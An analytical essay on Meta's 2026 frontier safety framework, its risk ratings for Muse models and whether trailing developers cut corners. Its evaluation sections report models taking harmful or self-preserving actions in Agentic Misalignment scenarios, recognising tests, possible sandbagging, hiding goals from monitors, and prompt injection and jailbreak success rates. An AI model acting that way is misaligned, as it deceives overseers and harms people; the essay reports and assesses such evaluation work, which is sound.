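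Meta also withholds certain safety tests from the teams that train its models, so that those teams can't tune a model to pass them. The 2025 framework had no similar rule, and it is a sensible precaution after the anonymous allegation that Llama 4's developers had considered training on test questions. But the rule covers only "specific" tests, and some of the benchmarks named in the framework, such as the hacking test Cybench, are public. The people who guard the withheld tests also answer to Wang, as do the people who train the models.

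### Does Meta have to release the model it tested?

Meta "typically" repeats its tests as a model nears the end of training, but the framework does not explicitly require it to identify the exact version it tested or to confirm that users will receive the same one. This is an obvious concern after the Maverick episode. Arena's current leaderboard rules are stricter on this point.

Safety tests can be useful even when the tested version differs from the released one. Meta deliberately tests versions without safeguards, such as the helpful-only one. If such a version can't help build a weapon, the more restricted one that users get probably can't either. The mismatch is dangerous when Meta keeps improving a model after its last full test, because the released version may then be more capable than the one tested.

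The framework requires a new preparedness report when a significant change to a model materially increases its capabilities in a risk area. After a smaller change, the model keeps its old risk threshold and needs at least equivalent safeguards. That is reasonable, since a 150-page report after every adjustment would be excessive. But Meta decides which changes are material, and a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a new report.

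Meta can also try unfinished models on a small percentage of its users before the final assessment. If an early version is likely to be more dangerous than anything Meta has deployed before, the company must first run a preliminary assessment and address any materially higher risk. The later report must include what Meta learned from these trials.

In practice, Meta has gone further than its rules require. It tested Muse Spark's training checkpoints and launch candidates, then did a final assessment before the wide release. Meta also warned that its results for the Meta AI assistant hold only near the launch date, because it often updates the surrounding system.

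### Did the law force the rewrite?

Meta described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and presented it as a response to more advanced models. It did not cite any law as a reason, but the text suggests that legal requirements strongly influenced parts of the framework.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Meta's new definition of a frontier model uses the same threshold and nearly the same wording. The law also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta's section on whistleblowers uses the same phrase.

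METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, offers another clue. The August version drew mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In November METR revised it to take account of SB 53 as well, adding sections on internal-use risk reports and a change log. Meta's 2026 framework added both. An internal-use report covers dangers from models that a company runs for its own staff, which outsiders would otherwise know nothing about. Meta promises to give authorities a summary "as appropriate."

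The European code seems to have had less influence, and Meta's framework falls well short of complying with all of it. Meta has promised to update the framework within 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework's "adequacy" or its own "adherence" has suffered, two words that also appear together in METR's template. But the risks to assess under the template always include harmful manipulation of large populations, and nuclear and radiological dangers as well as chemical and biological ones. Meta's framework omits manipulation and leaves nuclear and radiological risks for later study. Under the template, independent evaluators also get access to a developer's most capable models in most cases, while Meta promises to involve outside experts only "where appropriate."

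Neither set of rules required Meta to replace "uniquely enable" and "Do not release", the most disputed changes. METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe the risk tiers in its template or the safeguards attached to them. SB 53 also leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

A more likely explanation for the second change is that Meta's best models were no longer open-weight. "Deploy with mitigations" is a much stronger safeguard for a model that Meta runs on its own computers than for one that anyone can download and retrain. In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models." The new framework mentions sharing weights as a benefit but no longer includes that commitment.

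In June 2026, the White House urged Meta to join a voluntary program in which OpenAI, Google and others submitted their models for government review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). This pressure came too late to explain the April rewrite.

Version 2 was still in force on July 9, 2026, when Meta cited it in its report on Muse Spark 1.1, and there is no sign of a later version. Meta took 14 months to replace version 1. Under its new schedule, the next version is due by April 7, 2027.

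## How has Meta applied the framework to its Muse models?

Meta rated Muse Spark, its first Muse model, high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied. It released the model with protections it judged sufficient and published the test scores and its reasoning. Meta had disclosed nothing comparable for Llama 4. It wrote similar reports on two later versions of Muse Spark, but in October 2026 it let anyone download a newer version before it had published the full report on that model's risks.

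The table gives Meta's ratings for models without safeguards. Meta concluded that every release in the table met the framework's conditions, which require a residual risk of moderate or lower.

| Release in 2026 | Meta's report | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 8 | April 28 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 3 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
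| Muse Spark 1.1, July 9 | July 9 | High | High (not ruled out) | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer, August 10 | Model card | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) | Moderate or lower (inferred) |
| Muse Spark Open, October 15 | Model card, with a full report to follow | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

### Why did Meta rate Muse Spark high-risk?

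Meta ran two groups of biology and chemistry tests for its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The first covers scientific skills with both good and bad uses, such as working out why an experiment failed. The second covers the practical bottlenecks that usually stop people from acquiring, making or delivering a weapon.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which belongs to the first group, covers problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and a little above Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). Meta wrote that the model substantially outperformed human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

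Meta published no such score when it released Llama 4. In June 2026, 14 months after releasing the weights, it reported that Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on the same test, in a chart in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). By that measure, Maverick would have been much less help than Muse Spark to somebody working with viruses, which makes the decision to release its weights look safer in hindsight.

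On the bottleneck tests, Muse Spark scored 66.7% for chemical threats, 50.0% for biological threats and 92.0% for carrying out an operation. Meta compared it with three unnamed open-weight models. The strongest scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%, so people could already download a model about as capable in two of the three areas. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have cited this to argue for a lower rating. It rated Muse Spark high anyway, which suggests that the new standard made a practical difference.

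The rating is cautious. Meta could not "rule out" that the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe, but it did not find that the model would. Caution makes sense because question-and-answer tests can't show whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory. But readers can't tell from the rating whether Meta considered serious misuse likely or only possible.

Meta did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group develop a new kind of biological weapon, although it believed the model might pose similar risks there. It postponed that work until a later release required it, because people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products. This reason is partly convincing, since designing a new pathogen takes specialized software that the chat product didn't connect to. But a well-resourced group could still run that software itself and ask the chatbot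 for advice.

### How well did the safeguards work?

Meta described three kinds of protection against chemical and biological misuse. The system refuses dangerous questions. Meta also tries to detect and deter people who keep asking them, and monitors users' behavior over long periods for signs of a serious threat. It withheld the details to avoid helping people get around these protections.

Meta's system scored 98.0% on BioTIER, the set of biology questions for which the framework suggests a minimum of 80% safe responses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because Meta tested its own finished product, including the protections around the model, but tested its rivals' models through their APIs, without any extra protections those companies' apps may have.

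Even 98% leaves room for a persistent user. If someone asked 50 dangerous questions and each had an independent 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one unsafe answer would be

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Rough as it is, the calculation explains why Meta needs to watch accounts as well as train the model to refuse.

These protections made the product less useful. In its faster "Instant" mode, Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark on its own. Meta accepted these needless refusals even though they would displease users, which is some evidence that it took the risk seriously.

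Muse Spark's safeguards were weaker against more persistent attacks. In a test of general prohibited requests, an attacking model that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Opus 4.6. Outside testers also found a few ways around the safeguards, most of which Meta fixed before the launch.

Meta disclosed these weaknesses in the report, but in its launch-day post on April 8 it wrote that its results demonstrated "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured." The post also presented the preparedness report as one of that day's announcements, but the report is dated April 28. Meta may have published an earlier version or announced the report before it was ready. If the report was first published on April 28, people used the model for 20 days before outsiders could read about its weaknesses.

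### Weak at hacking, mixed on control

Muse Spark's cyber rating was moderate or lower, mainly because the model was worse than its rivals at long agentic tasks, a weakness that also held it back as a product. It solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in Cybench with one attempt at each, while Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% of a nearly identical set. The framework's screening test allows ten attempts, so Muse Spark might have reached the 75% mark there. But it completed none of the ten longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench.

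To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta tested the model's skill at AI research and at evading monitoring. On AIRS-Bench, an AI research test on which 100 represents the best human results, Muse Spark scored 64.8, against 74 to 79 for its three main rivals. It also struggled to pursue a hidden goal while doing another task, a skill it would need to fool a monitor. Meta rated this risk moderate or lower too.

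The result of the Agentic Misalignment test is in some tension with that conclusion. The test puts a model in fictional situations where a harmful act would serve its goals or keep it running. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so slightly more often, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 never did. Meta considered the behavior acceptable for the time being, partly because Meta AI did not yet let the model act so independently.

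Another test, PropensityBench, gave the opposite impression. It offers a model simulated tools, some of them dangerous, and adds pressures such as limited resources to see which tools it picks. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Muse Spark was less likely to take high-risk actions than other leading models. The benchmark has 5,874 scenarios, so the result is unlikely to be luck. More probably, whether a model misbehaves depends heavily on the situation, and neither test predicts its behavior in general.

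### Did Muse Spark recognize its tests?

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could behave differently with real users.

In Meta's own follow-up, Muse Spark wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's unpublished tests. The public benchmarks may be easier to recognize because their questions, or discussions of them, are online. Meta then checked 20 evaluations for signs that this awareness had changed the model's behavior, and found evidence in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch.

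Meta also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests to hide what it can do. On the tests of dangerous capabilities, Muse Spark almost never mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and Meta found insufficient evidence of sandbagging. Meta concluded that the scores most likely reflected the model's real abilities.

That conclusion is easiest to accept for biology, where Muse Spark scored well enough to earn the high rating, so any attempt to look harmless failed. For hacking and loss of control, the reassurance came from low scores, so hidden ability would matter more. Meta mostly counted suspicions the model stated, but a model may change its behavior without saying why. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone can't rule this out.

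### When did users get Contemplating mode?

Meta gave Contemplating mode, which runs several copies of Muse Spark at once, the same ratings as the ordinary model. The mode scored higher on questions about human pathogens (60.9%, up from 55.7%) and on a test of laboratory protocols (93.7%, up from 87.3%), but slightly lower on molecular biology. Its share of safe responses on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, still well above the suggested minimum.

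Meta ran no new agentic hacking tests and gave two reasons. Users could reach the mode only through a chat window, without the tools an automated attack would need. Meta had also determined that, for a given number of tokens, the mode would not make Muse Spark meaningfully better at attacks. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker because the mode is meant to use far more computation on a problem than the ordinary model does.

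Meta named its outside advisers on biology for this report: Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio, which helped create the virology test. They helped design the tests and interpret the results, among other things, but Meta's staff wrote the report and Meta made the decision.

Some users probably had Contemplating mode before the report, which is dated June 3. Eight weeks earlier, in its April 8 launch post, Meta was already promoting Muse Spark's support for "multi-agent orchestration," the technique behind the mode. When Meta advertised a benchmark score for the mode that month, it was beginning to offer it. The framework allows limited trials after a preliminary assessment, and Meta disclosed such trials for both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, but it mentioned none when describing how it governed the Contemplating release. Meta most likely began with a small rollout and released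 the mode more widely in June, but its documents don't confirm this.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the second high rating

Meta did better on timing with Muse Spark 1.1. The report and the launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, are both dated July 9. Outsiders still had no chance to comment before the release, but customers could read about the risks on launch day.

This version was much better at agentic work, and therefore at hacking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on a single attempt.

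| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| ExploitGym | Not reported | 0.8 | 14.8 |

Meta decided it could no longer rule out a high cyber rating before safeguards. The model easily passed the framework's simple screening level but almost always failed the hardest tests, so Meta could have argued for a lower rating. It chose the stricter one while its model was still well behind GPT-5.5, which is how the framework should work for a developer that trails its rivals.

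The new API made the safeguards more important because developers can use it to write their own instructions for the model, connect it to other software and have it carry out many steps without a person watching. Meta based its assessment on the API because it gives users the most freedom, and added safeguards designed for the API.

On Meta's test of requests for help with cyber misuse, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. For the most catastrophic requests, Muse Spark 1.1's rate was 3.9%, slightly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Meta also reduced needless refusals of cybersecurity questions from 11.0% to 5.7%, so it did not get these results simply by making the model refuse more often.

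Muse Spark 1.1 also resisted prompt injection much better. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to follow. The attacks' success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. Meta still advised developers to limit which tools the model could use and to isolate it from other systems.

Harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Better training may account for the whole drop, but some of it could come from the model recognizing the scenario. The test is public, and the original Muse Spark was ten times as likely to suspect an evaluation on public tests as on Meta's own. The score on a set of Google DeepMind tests that measure a model's awareness of its own situation also rose, from 29.3% to 55.1%. The 1.1% figure would be more reliable if it were repeated on scenarios the model could not have encountered before.

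Some of the July scores for the original Muse Spark also differ from those Meta published in April. For example, its average on a group of biological design tasks was 46.2% in April and 39.2% in July, which makes the new model's 55.2% look like a bigger increase. Meta may have changed the tests or how it ran them, so it is safer to compare scores within one report than between reports.

Meta again rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. It kept the high rating for biology and chemistry, finding that Muse Spark 1.1 was somewhat more capable but created no new kinds of risk. As in April, the high rating covered the spread of known weapons but not the development of new ones.

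### The later closed models

Meta had released two more versions of Muse Spark by early September. Under the framework, each needed a new report only if Meta judged it materially more capable in a risk area. Safety testing held back the "max" setting of Muse Spark 1.3, which suggests that the process could delay a product, if only briefly.

Muse Wonder was a larger change. Meta called the Wonder models its most capable, so the framework should clearly cover them. The launch post included a safety section and linked to a report on the models' evaluations. Much of Meta's public emphasis was on agents. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the protections for models that act for a user, and Meta said that Wonder checks with people before it takes important actions.

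This helps prevent mistakes, such as an agent canceling the wrong flight, but it does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm and will approve every step.

### What can outsiders judge?

Outside experts have contributed tests and tried to break Meta's safeguards, but Meta assigns the risk ratings itself. The published outside assessments measure other things, and Stelling and colleagues and Stanford CRFM did their work before the Muse models existed.

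A newer assessment, the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), evaluated the public summary of Muse Spark's training data in July 2026. Meta had last updated the summary on July 8, three months after releasing the model. The lab scored the summary for qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness. It got 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness, and did worst on accessibility (35). The assessment did not cover the model's safety, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon.

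Meta tested Muse Spark against what it called an internal behavior specification. Readers had only the scores, so they could compare models but could not judge whether the rules were sensible. In its July report, Meta added a taxonomy of the principles it tests for.

Meta's internal-use reports will be harder to check because Meta promised summaries only to authorities. The public may never learn whether the reports exist or what they contain.

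### Can a high-risk model have open weights?

Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open-weight model from August, has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. In the model card, which the software company Unsloth reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta said the framework did not cover Glimmer because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but Meta assessed it anyway.

Meta tested Glimmer for biological and chemical risks and found them moderate or lower. It ran no separate risk tests for hacking or loss of control. Instead, it reasonably inferred that those risks were also moderate or lower, because Glimmer was weaker than Muse Spark, which had already received that rating in both areas. The model card does not mention any attempt to retrain Glimmer on dangerous material, which the framework would have required for a covered open-weight model.

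The table compares percentage scores on three tests of practical biology. The scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 come from Meta's model card for Glimmer.

| Model | Open weights? | Molecular biology | Virology | Human pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 41.2 | 26.1 | 44.9 |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | 41.5 | 37.0 | 52.3 |
| Muse Spark | No | 54.4 | 49.7 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No | 53.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 |
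| Kimi K3 | Yes | 58.9 | 48.0 | 59.6 |

Glimmer scores well below Kimi K3 on all three tests, and Meta used this as part of its case for release. The comparison is fair here because anyone can already download Kimi K3.

Muse Spark Open is much harder to defend in this way. Meta released it on October 15. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the version that Meta could not clear of high risk in two areas. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. A person can run it at home on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

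Meta had described three protections for the original Muse Spark. Only the refusals can still work once a model is downloaded, and retraining can remove them. Meta released the model with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two main ways of changing a model's behavior after its initial training. Honest developers need these methods to adapt the model to their work.

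Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights were open, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release." It left the detailed results to the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon." The announcement itself does not give the risk rating before safeguards or say whether Meta tried to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Meta had left such retraining out of its tests of earlier closed models on the grounds that users did not have the weights, which was not true of this model.

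Meta could have satisfied the framework in several ways. It might have retrained the model on dangerous material and found that the retrained model still couldn't substantially contribute to an attack, though that would be a little surprising after the findings on Muse Spark 1.1. It might have removed some of the dangerous knowledge instead of only teaching the model to refuse, which would be a stronger safeguard if it survived retraining. It might also have relied on a comparison with Kimi K3, whose biology scores were close to those of Muse Spark 1.1. That comparison would suggest a small added danger in biology, but it is less persuasive than it was for Glimmer because Muse Spark 1.1 had beaten Kimi on two of the three tests.

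Meta also used a new name for its policy, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework." This may only be a new title for the 2026 framework. If it is a different document, its rules for open weights may also be different.

Meta's choice of which model to open suggests some restraint. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights. It eventually opened the older version 1.2, which had been in use as a closed model for ten weeks. Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance. Holding back the newest models gives Meta time to learn how people misuse them before it gives up control, though keeping its best model closed also makes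 commercial sense.

The order of release and report matters more for Muse Spark Open than it did for Muse Spark in April. If outsiders had found a serious mistake in the first Muse Spark report, Meta could have strengthened its filters the same day or taken the model offline. Meta can't do either for downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open.

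## Does the case show that falling behind makes a developer cut corners?

In April 2025 Meta was behind its rivals, and it advertised a score that belonged to an unreleased model. By October 2026 it had almost caught up, and it labeled its models clearly. But Meta changed a great deal else in those eighteen months, and its safety work followed a different course from its benchmark reporting, so the timing doesn't establish that lagging caused the bad behavior or that catching up ended it.

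### What would count against the claim?

The claim is that a developer becomes less honest about its results and does worse safety work as it falls behind, then improves on both as it catches up. It would be wrong about Meta if Meta had been candid when it was far behind, or had improved its safety work well before its models caught up. It would also look doubtful if leading developers were making the same choices in the same months.

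Testing the claim also requires deciding in advance how to measure whether a developer is behind. In early 2025 Meta trailed OpenAI in reasoning and DeepSeek in open-weight models, but its Arena score put it second. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can nearly always find one on which Meta was behind. The fairest single measure is probably the gap between Meta's best model and the best model from any developer.

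### The race model

The usual theoretical source for this worry is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

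A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for "enmity." When $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How much risk each team takes depends on what the teams know about one another. Suppose each of $n$ teams knows its own capability, $x$, but nobody else's. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, a team chooses

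$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With six teams and an enmity of 0.5, the denominator is 3.5. A weak team with a capability of 0.7 would choose a safety level of 0.2, while a strong one with 2.8 would choose 0.8. The weak team gambles because it will probably lose anyway, and the extra danger only matters if it wins. This version of the model supports the claim about laggards.

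The result changes if everyone's capabilities are public. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1 - e)$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

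The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if its advantage is larger than $e$. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 if its advantage is 0.4, but only 0.2 if its advantage is 0.1. In this model, the danger comes from a leader with a close rival. A developer far behind makes little difference until it starts to catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't even know their own capability. These teams all choose the same level of safety, so being ahead or behind doesn't affect their choice.

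Real AI developers are somewhere between the public and private versions of the model. They can learn a lot about rivals' released systems from benchmarks and leaderboards, but they know much less about what those rivals have in training. The more developers know about their rivals, the less the model supports the claim about Meta in 2025, and the more reason it gives to worry about the leaders when Meta closed in on them in 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already close to each other by then, so Meta can't have reduced the leader's advantage much.

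The model assumes a single race with one winner, and both assumptions seriously limit how well it applies here. Developers now release new AI models every few weeks and can recover from a bad one. Zuckerberg and Wang's October interview with Cheeky Pint included a segment on why AI won't be winner-take-all. If Meta's leaders believe that, they have less reason to gamble than the teams in the model.

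It also covers only safety, not honesty. One could extend it to let a trailing team exaggerate its capability, making the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that mistook an advantage of 0.4 for one of 0.2 would cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. Overstated results would then reduce safety as well as mislead consumers. In practice, Meta's rivals could download Maverick on launch day and test it themselves, so the Arena score probably didn't mislead any of them for long.

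### Meta's record

The table sets Meta's position against its conduct. The gaps for 2026 are on Artificial Analysis' index.

| Period | Meta's position | Reporting of results | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Well behind | Llama 2 paper disclosed benchmark contamination | No frontier safety policy yet |
| July 2024 | Close to the leaders | Modest claims and a long research paper | No frontier safety policy yet |
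| April 2025 | Behind | Advertised an unreleased variant's score | Framework in force, but no risk ratings published |
| April 2026 | Fourth | Detailed methods, but a headline score from a mode few people could use | Broader framework with reworded release rules; risk report dated 20 days after launch |
| July to September 2026 | Nine points behind, then five | Named the versions tested, but advertised "max" early | Risk report on launch day in July; "max" held back for safety testing |
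| October 2026 | Two points behind | Clearly labeled models | Open weights released before the full risk report |

Meta's record on honesty supports the claim fairly well. Its one serious misrepresentation came just after it had lost the open-weight lead to DeepSeek, and its later lapses were much smaller.

But Meta was also behind in 2023, probably further behind than in 2025, and that year it still published evidence that some of its own benchmark results might be too high. Perhaps a developer is more likely to cut corners after losing a lead than if it never had one. In 2023 Meta had little reputation in language models to protect, and by 2025 it had publicly promoted Llama as the model to build on. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the Meta case, so that case can't also confirm it.

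Meta's reporting also improved fairly early. The company was explaining its test methods in detail by the launch of Muse Spark, and in July, when it was still nine points behind, it began naming the versions it had tested. If its competitive position determined its honesty, the improvement should have come later.

The safety record fits the claim much less well. Meta removed "Do not release" from its framework while it was behind, but in the same document it added loss of control to the risks it covers, ended the exemption for a developer that trails its rivals, and promised to publish a risk report for every covered release. It then rated its own models cautiously. A developer cutting safety work to catch up would be unlikely to do all this voluntarily.

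One detail in the 2026 framework does look like a rule that Meta fitted to its model. The framework gives a rate of harmful actions of "at most 50%" on the Agentic Misalignment test as an example of an acceptable result. Muse Spark, which Meta released the next day, scored 47.7%, just under that limit. Two of its main rivals scored zero, which makes 50% a very loose limit.

The limit of fifty may have an innocent explanation. It is a round number, Meta called it illustrative, and it applies only once a model has reached certain levels of skill. No document shows that Meta's staff chose it knowing Muse Spark's result. Still, the limit is better evidence that falling behind makes a developer cut corners than the reworded release rules are, because new laws and clearer drafting can't easily explain it.

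Zuckerberg has also said that Meta held back a product, Muse, for months. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that he mentioned the delay in September while arguing that AI companies already have powerful commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe. If Meta delayed Muse for safety, it did so while behind its competitors, which is the opposite of cutting corners. But this is Zuckerberg's own account, and he was using it to argue against an industrywide slowdown.

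The release of Muse Spark Open also complicates the claim. Meta published the open weights before the full evaluation, even though it was closer to the overall lead that month than at any other point since Llama 4. It was still behind Moonshot in open-weight models, so the release fits the claim only if the open-weight race matters more than the general one.

### Other explanations

Financial pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause of Meta's overstated results. Meta makes its money from advertising and doesn't need early revenue from AI, which let it delay Llama 4, abandon Behemoth and start again with a new team. It should also have had less temptation than a startup to exaggerate, yet it advertised the Arena score while its finances were comfortable. Its reporting was better in late 2026, when its finances were much tighter. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026)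 points out that Meta by then had to justify a 101% increase in capital spending, partly through Muse subscriptions at $20 or $100 a month.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta's shareholder votes explains how the company could change direction so quickly and at such expense. It can't by itself explain why Meta behaved differently in 2024, 2025 and 2026, because he had that control throughout. It does predict that Meta's policy will follow his opinions wherever the company ranks. This fits his opposition to a coordinated slowdown, which he expressed in September 2026 and, as Forlini reports, again in October, when he said Meta had reached the frontier.

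Meta's commitment to open weights is a better explanation for several of its choices. A company whose strategy depended on having the best free model would be especially alarmed by DeepSeek and keen to advertise Llama 4 as a success. It would also want a safety policy that rarely blocked a release, and the "uniquely enable" standard gave it one in 2025. Once Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best models, it could accept stricter rules more easily. Commitment to open weights explains the experimental variant less well, because a company committed to openness would be expected to release its most popular Llama 4 model, and Meta never did.

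Poor management would produce mistakes that hurt Meta as well as ones that helped it, and the Llama 4 launch had plenty of both. Meta released the models before common software could run them properly, which lowered some of their scores. The 2025 framework defined the models it covered in two different ways. According to eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*, Meta spent so much on hiring afterwards because its credibility had "imploded" and it had to rebuild from scratch. If poor management was the cause, reporting should have improved once new managers arrived, even if the models were still behind, and it did.

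But disorganization doesn't explain the variant itself. People at Meta tuned it for conversation and put its score in the announcement. Both acts were deliberate, even if nobody considered how readers would understand them.

Meta may also have become more careful because outsiders caught it. After April 2025, reporters and testers had a reason to check its claims, and Arena later required tested and released models to be identical. If this scrutiny was the cause, Meta's reporting would have improved after the scandal regardless of how it ranked against competitors, so the evidence can't separate the effect of scrutiny from that of better management.

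New laws can account for much of the change in safety disclosure. The clearest sign is that other companies responded to the same rules. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices matched California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. Laws should affect companies whether they are ahead or behind, and should mostly increase what companies publish.

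Legal requirements may even have encouraged softer promises. In the text that METR quotes, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that broke a flat promise such as "Do not release" used to risk embarrassment, but now it risks breaking the law, so a cautious lawyer would prefer a promise with conditions. This is an inference about incentives, since no document shows Meta's lawyers giving such advice, but it would explain how the same law could lead to both more disclosure and looser wording.

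### Did the whole industry loosen its policies?

If all developers were loosening their safety policies, falling behind would not be needed to explain why Meta changed its own. OpenAI is the best documented comparison. Ten days after the Llama 4 launch, it revised the policy that governs its most dangerous models (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026 it announced much stricter controls (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The table also uses METR's December 2025 comparison and METR's *Published company policies*, which lists a newer version of Anthropic's policy.

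| Developer | Date | Policy or change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | Allowed high-capability systems with sufficient safeguards; left room to respond to rivals; moved persuasion out of the framework | Mixed, partly looser |
| OpenAI | August 18, 2026 | Paused some training; required more isolation and monitoring; planned to revise its framework | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind | In force by December 2025 | Version 3.0, which covers manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, hacking and AI research | Unclear |
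| Anthropic | By June 2026 | Version 3.1 had replaced version 2.2 | Unclear |
| xAI | In force by December 2025 | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control; no conditions for halting development | Unclear |
| Meta | April 7, 2026 | Reworded release rules; covered more models and risks; required published reports | Mostly tighter |

The evidence for a general loosening of safety policies comes mainly from OpenAI in 2025, because neither a version number nor a list of a policy's contents at one date shows whether the policy became stricter or looser.

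That evidence seriously weakens the claim that falling behind makes a developer cut corners, because OpenAI was ahead of Meta at the time. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk," according to Fortune (2025). Its new policy allowed the release of a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Meta made nearly the same change a year later, when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations."

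Ideas also seem to have moved from Meta to OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 policy covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta had published four very similar tests ten weeks earlier. Whether or not either company copied the other, they were converging on the same type of policy, and Meta's rank is a poor explanation for wording that a leading developer had already adopted.

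The clause about rivals is closer to the race model. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune took this to include even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach a dangerous equilibrium by each reducing safety a little in response to the others. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. These conditions would slow such a decline in safety but might not stop it, especially if each company thought it was being more careful than the last.

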